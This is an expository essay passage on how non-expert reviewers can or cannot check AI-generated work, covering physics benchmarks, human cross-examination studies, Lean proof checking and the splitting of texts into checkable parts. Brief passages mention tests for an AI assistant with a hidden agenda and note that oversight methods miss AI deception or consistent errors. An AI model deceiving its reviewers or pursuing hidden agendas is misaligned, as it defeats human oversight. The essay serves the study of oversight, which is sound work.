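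- Language models now write texts whose content goes beyond what many reviewers know.
- Those reviewers therefore have to judge by surface signs, such as fluent prose, a confident tone or a long list of sources.

Models can now do work that many of their reviewers could not. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on 50 unpublished calculations from current research in theoretical physics. A world expert in the right specialty could typically do one in a day or less. GPT-6 Astra got the right final answer to 49 of them, at an average cost of under $3 each. Chandra and colleagues doubt that any physicist has the expertise to attempt more than a fraction of the problems.

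Some work is much easier to check than to produce, which weakens the claim that people must know what a text should contain to judge it.

### When checking is easier than producing

Finding two whole numbers greater than 1 that multiply to 8,051 takes a while by hand. But anyone given 83 and 97 can check them by multiplying, even without knowing how to find them.

People can check some generated text that they could not have written. A reviewer who knows no housing law can follow a citation and see whether the cited Act contains the quoted sentence. Someone who couldn't write a program can run it and see what it does. A computer can verify a proof that the reader doesn't understand.

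Each of these tests covers only part of the work. The quoted sentence may be in the Act, but a later section may make an exception to it. Running a program shows only what it does with the inputs someone thought to try. In the coding experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, people had to know what the program was for to think of testing a refund, but they did not need to know how to write the program.

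So a reviewer needs to know the criteria a correct text must meet, which can be much less than knowing what it should contain. This leaves open how well people check a text when they don't know what it should contain and have no decisive test for it.

### Questioning a model about its own answers

*Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments with questions on contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. Each question had two possible answers. Participants knew that the model was usually but not always right, and its actual accuracy was 75%.

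In the first experiment, 192 people recruited online each answered four questions, one on each subject. They first guessed the answer on their own. Half of them then read two arguments by the model, one for each answer. Everyone then questioned the model freely and answered again. The instructions suggested ways to cross-examine the model, such as asking about each answer separately. People typically spent about seven minutes on a question.

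Their accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, but copying the model's answer every time would have given them 75%. People who had read both arguments reached 73% and the others 69%, and the planned tests found no overall benefit from the arguments. An exploratory analysis found that the arguments helped on the questions the model got wrong, without noticeably lowering accuracy on the rest. This is encouraging because reviewers are needed to catch the model's mistakes, but the finding needs repeating.

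Each participant faced exactly one question that the model had got wrong. Only 72 of the 192 participants (37.5%) answered it correctly, compared with about 50% expected by chance. In 20 of those 72 cases, the model had given an argument for the right answer when the participant asked. In another 40, participants noticed contradictions in the model's replies or pieced the answer together from several of them. Looking for contradictions is a real test that needs little knowledge of the subject, but Recchia and colleagues point out that it would fail against a model whose mistakes are consistent.

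The second experiment gave people more time and outside sources. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers answered 48 questions each. For each question, they read an answer written by GPT-4 and then spent about 20 minutes researching it online without using AI. Half of the freelancers also received a list of questions to research, also written by GPT-4. For a Lojban translation of "I could do nothing but cry", the list began with the exact meanings of the two verbs that distinguished the possible answers. A separate group of ten people did the research without seeing an AI answer.

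| | Average accuracy | Standard deviation between people |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's answers | 75% | – |
| People who saw GPT-4's answer | 74% | 4 points |
| People who saw GPT-4's answer and its research questions | 73% | 6 points |
| People who saw neither (10 people) | 73% | 12 points |

The difference between the two main groups could be due to chance. The comparison is also a weak test of good guidance, because experts thought only about 40% of the research questions were likely to help. But the small spread among people who saw GPT-4's answer suggests most of them largely followed it. After their research they were more confident in its answer, even when it was wrong. Recchia and colleagues think finding support for any of the answer's claims may have made people trust its conclusion.

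Two of the ten people without AI answers scored 90% and 88%, higher than all 106 others, which shows that some non-experts could find most of the answers with a search engine and enough care. Another two scored only 50% and 58%. The group was too small to show that people research better alone, and Recchia and colleagues did not assign people to it at random.

An earlier experiment by Bowman and colleagues (2022) had a more encouraging result, with people who consulted a model doing better than both the model alone and people working alone. When Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the data, they found that people did worse on the factual questions if they went beyond one exchange with the model. Some of the original gain might have come from people giving their own answer when they knew it and otherwise accepting the model's. This strategy raises scores without anyone judging the model's reasoning,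 and it helps less as models become able to answer more of the questions that people can.

The models in these experiments are old, and choosing between two answers is a narrower task than reviewing a letter. Still, the results support the pessimistic argument when reviewers lack both knowledge and a good test. A newer model would probably make fewer mistakes, but nothing in these experiments suggests that people would catch the remaining ones more easily.

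### Choosing between two candidate answers

Showing people more than one answer can also help, because it lets them compare. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues tested this in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, using questions on which GPT-5-mini had reported low confidence. Participants saw the model's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation. On the 122 questions used for the final comparison, their accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, compared with 37.7% for the model alone.

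Most of the improvement came from adopting correct suggestions. Accuracy rose by 17.4 percentage points (about eight more correct answers) on the 46 questions the model got right, and by 5.3 points (about four more) on the 76 it got wrong. The smaller rise could be due to chance. The study had too few questions to rule out a modest benefit where the model was wrong, though committees in the study by Shi and colleagues did worse on such questions when they had suggestions. Xu and colleagues also found that people tended to settle on the first suggestion and discount the second, even when the second was correct.

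People without help had little to add. On a larger set of 952 questions, the majority answer of a small group of people was right 49.9% of the time, compared with 68.9% for the model. People did about as well as the model on one of the few exceptions, a test of whether an AI assistant had a hidden agenda, where they scored 83% and the model 82%. People detected familiar kinds of manipulation, while the model detected technical threats. This fits the idea that reviewers contribute most where they have knowledge of their own.

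### When the expert's answer is wrong

Like reviewers' grades, an expert's solution may need checking before it can serve as a standard. Chandra and colleagues asked physicists for problems whose answers were easy to verify and hard to guess. They also had the agents convert formulas to numbers, which made the answers easy to compare with the experts'. At first, they marked several more of GPT-6 Astra's answers wrong than in their final count. When they consulted the experts, they found subtle errors in the experts' solutions. After the experts corrected these, Astra's answer turned out to be right in all of these cases.

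A few errors in the answer key matter a lot when the model is rarely wrong. If the key had contained four errors, the first marking would have given Astra five mistakes instead of one. Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, report a similar problem with leading physics tests. Experts who regraded the answers found that some of the evaluations were broken and that the best models were close to the maximum score.

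A non-expert could have noticed that Astra's number differed from the physicists' number, but it took an expert to find out which was wrong.

### What a proof checker settles

Mathematical proofs are the kind of work best suited to checking by computer. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. It withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) explains that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one paper and a construction that the other two depended on.

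About 45% of the manuscripts came with code in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs, but the three withdrawn papers had none. A Lean file states a theorem and gives a proof of it. The checker rejects the proof unless every step follows from the axioms, the definitions and earlier results. It would have rejected a step with a wrong sign, however persuasive the surrounding argument was.

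But the checker can't tell whether the formal statement says what the author meant. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a mathematics blog, gives an example that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem:

for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, if n ≥ 3, then aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ

In Lean the natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. Lean accepts it as meaningful but would reject any proof of it. A mistake that makes a statement too easy to prove is more dangerous. For example, if a theorem's conditions contradict each other, it applies to nothing, and the checker will accept a proof from which the reader learns nothing.

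Sometimes the code proves a true statement other than the paper's main theorem. Of 290 theorems in OpenAI's release that came with Lean code, Xena counts about 38 for which the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper announces a proof of a conjecture that had been open since 1960, but its code proves only a corollary. OpenAI had not claimed otherwise. Its *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* describes the code as covering "many of the proofs" and promises more.

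People therefore have much less to read, but they have to read it carefully. Andrew Wiles's 129-page proof took months to verify, according to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem*. In 2026, Claude took 11 days to write a 13-million-line version that a computer could check. Anthropic says that people wrote only one line of the Lean code, the statement of the theorem. A reader who trusts the checker and the standard definitions can concentrate on that line. According to noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*, people checking a separate set of ten results have twelve statements to read instead of 249 pages.

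Other statements are much longer because they depend on definitions that Lean's standard library lacks. A formal statement of the classification of finite simple groups requires about 5,600 lines of crucial definitions. The Xena post reports that its author had met nobody who claimed to have checked all the difficult definitions carefully.

Five physicists faced this problem when they reviewed OpenAI's proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, exists in a precise mathematical sense. Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) write in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* that a computer settles whether such a proof is valid, and that the hard question is "whether the theorem proved is the one announced". In early November, they were comparing the definitions with the standard ones in physics and mathematics. They found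 that the formal theorem was at first "a bit too weak" to show that OpenAI had constructed Yang–Mills theory, so they devised stronger tests, which the proof passed. They didn't have to be able to produce the proof themselves, but only someone with deep knowledge of the theory could have noticed the gap.

The checking software can also have faults. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a bug that let the company display a nonsensical proof of the theorem with Lean's usual marks of approval. Two parts of the software gave different results for the contents of the same piece of text, which created a contradiction from which anything could be proved. Lean's developers have fixed the bug. A command that lists a proof's assumptions would have exposed the trick by showing an extra one. Lean's reference manual puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs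 in the same class as code written to mislead, and sets out stricter checks for them. A non-expert can run those checks by following instructions, but it takes a mathematician to judge what the theorem means.

### Which texts can be split into checkable parts?

A reviewer who can't judge a whole text may still be able to check its parts. This is enough only if the text must be good whenever all the parts pass. A proof comes close, and most other texts leave more to judge:

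| Text | What a non-expert can test | What someone still has to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Proof with Lean code | Whether each step follows | Whether the formal statement means what the paper announces |
| Program | What it does with chosen inputs | Whether those inputs cover what users need |
| Letter based on a case record | Dates, sums, standard paragraphs and requested documents | Whether the tenant will understand it |
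| Summary of a long report | Whether the report supports each sentence | Whether the summary gives each point its proper weight |
| Advice | The facts and figures it relies on | Whether it is the right course for this person |

If a model's summary mentions five of a report's 40 findings, a reviewer can check the summary's sentences with five look-ups. To judge whether the summary is balanced, the reviewer has to compare those five findings with the 35 it left out and decide which matter most to the reader. One of the care summaries that Rickman studied left out a woman's serious fall and neck fracture, though it contained no false sentences. A list of essential points, written by someone who knows the subject, makes some of these omissions easy to find. But writing the list takes the judgement that the reviewer lacks, and two experts may reasonably disagree about what belongs on it.

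Advice is even harder to check, because some of what makes it good is not in the text or its sources. Suppose a letter advises a tenant to accept a flat because the rent is £40 a month lower and a second refusal would take her off the waiting list. The office can check both statements. But whether she should accept also depends on how likely a better offer is and how much she minds living further from her mother. She might do better to exchange homes with another tenant, which the letter doesn't mention. If she accepts and is unhappy, that won't prove the advice was wrong, because nobody will know what the next offer would have been.

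When a model splits a question into subtasks, it can leave out the one that matters. Xu and colleagues had GPT-5-mini break questions into an average of about nine subtasks and pass the ones it was unsure of to people. Accuracy rose by 25 percentage points on questions about long texts and by 10 on questions that needed a web search, though each group contained few questions. The method failed on tests of whether an AI was being deceptive. For example, the model might respond to a conversation about gardening with subtasks about the gardening advice, so nobody would be asked whether the AI was behaving suspiciously.

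An office can make advice easier to check by asking the model for less. The letter could list the tenant's options, with the rule and deadline for each, instead of recommending a flat. Reviewers could check every entry against the office's rules, and a housing officer who knows the local waiting times could discuss the choice with the tenant.
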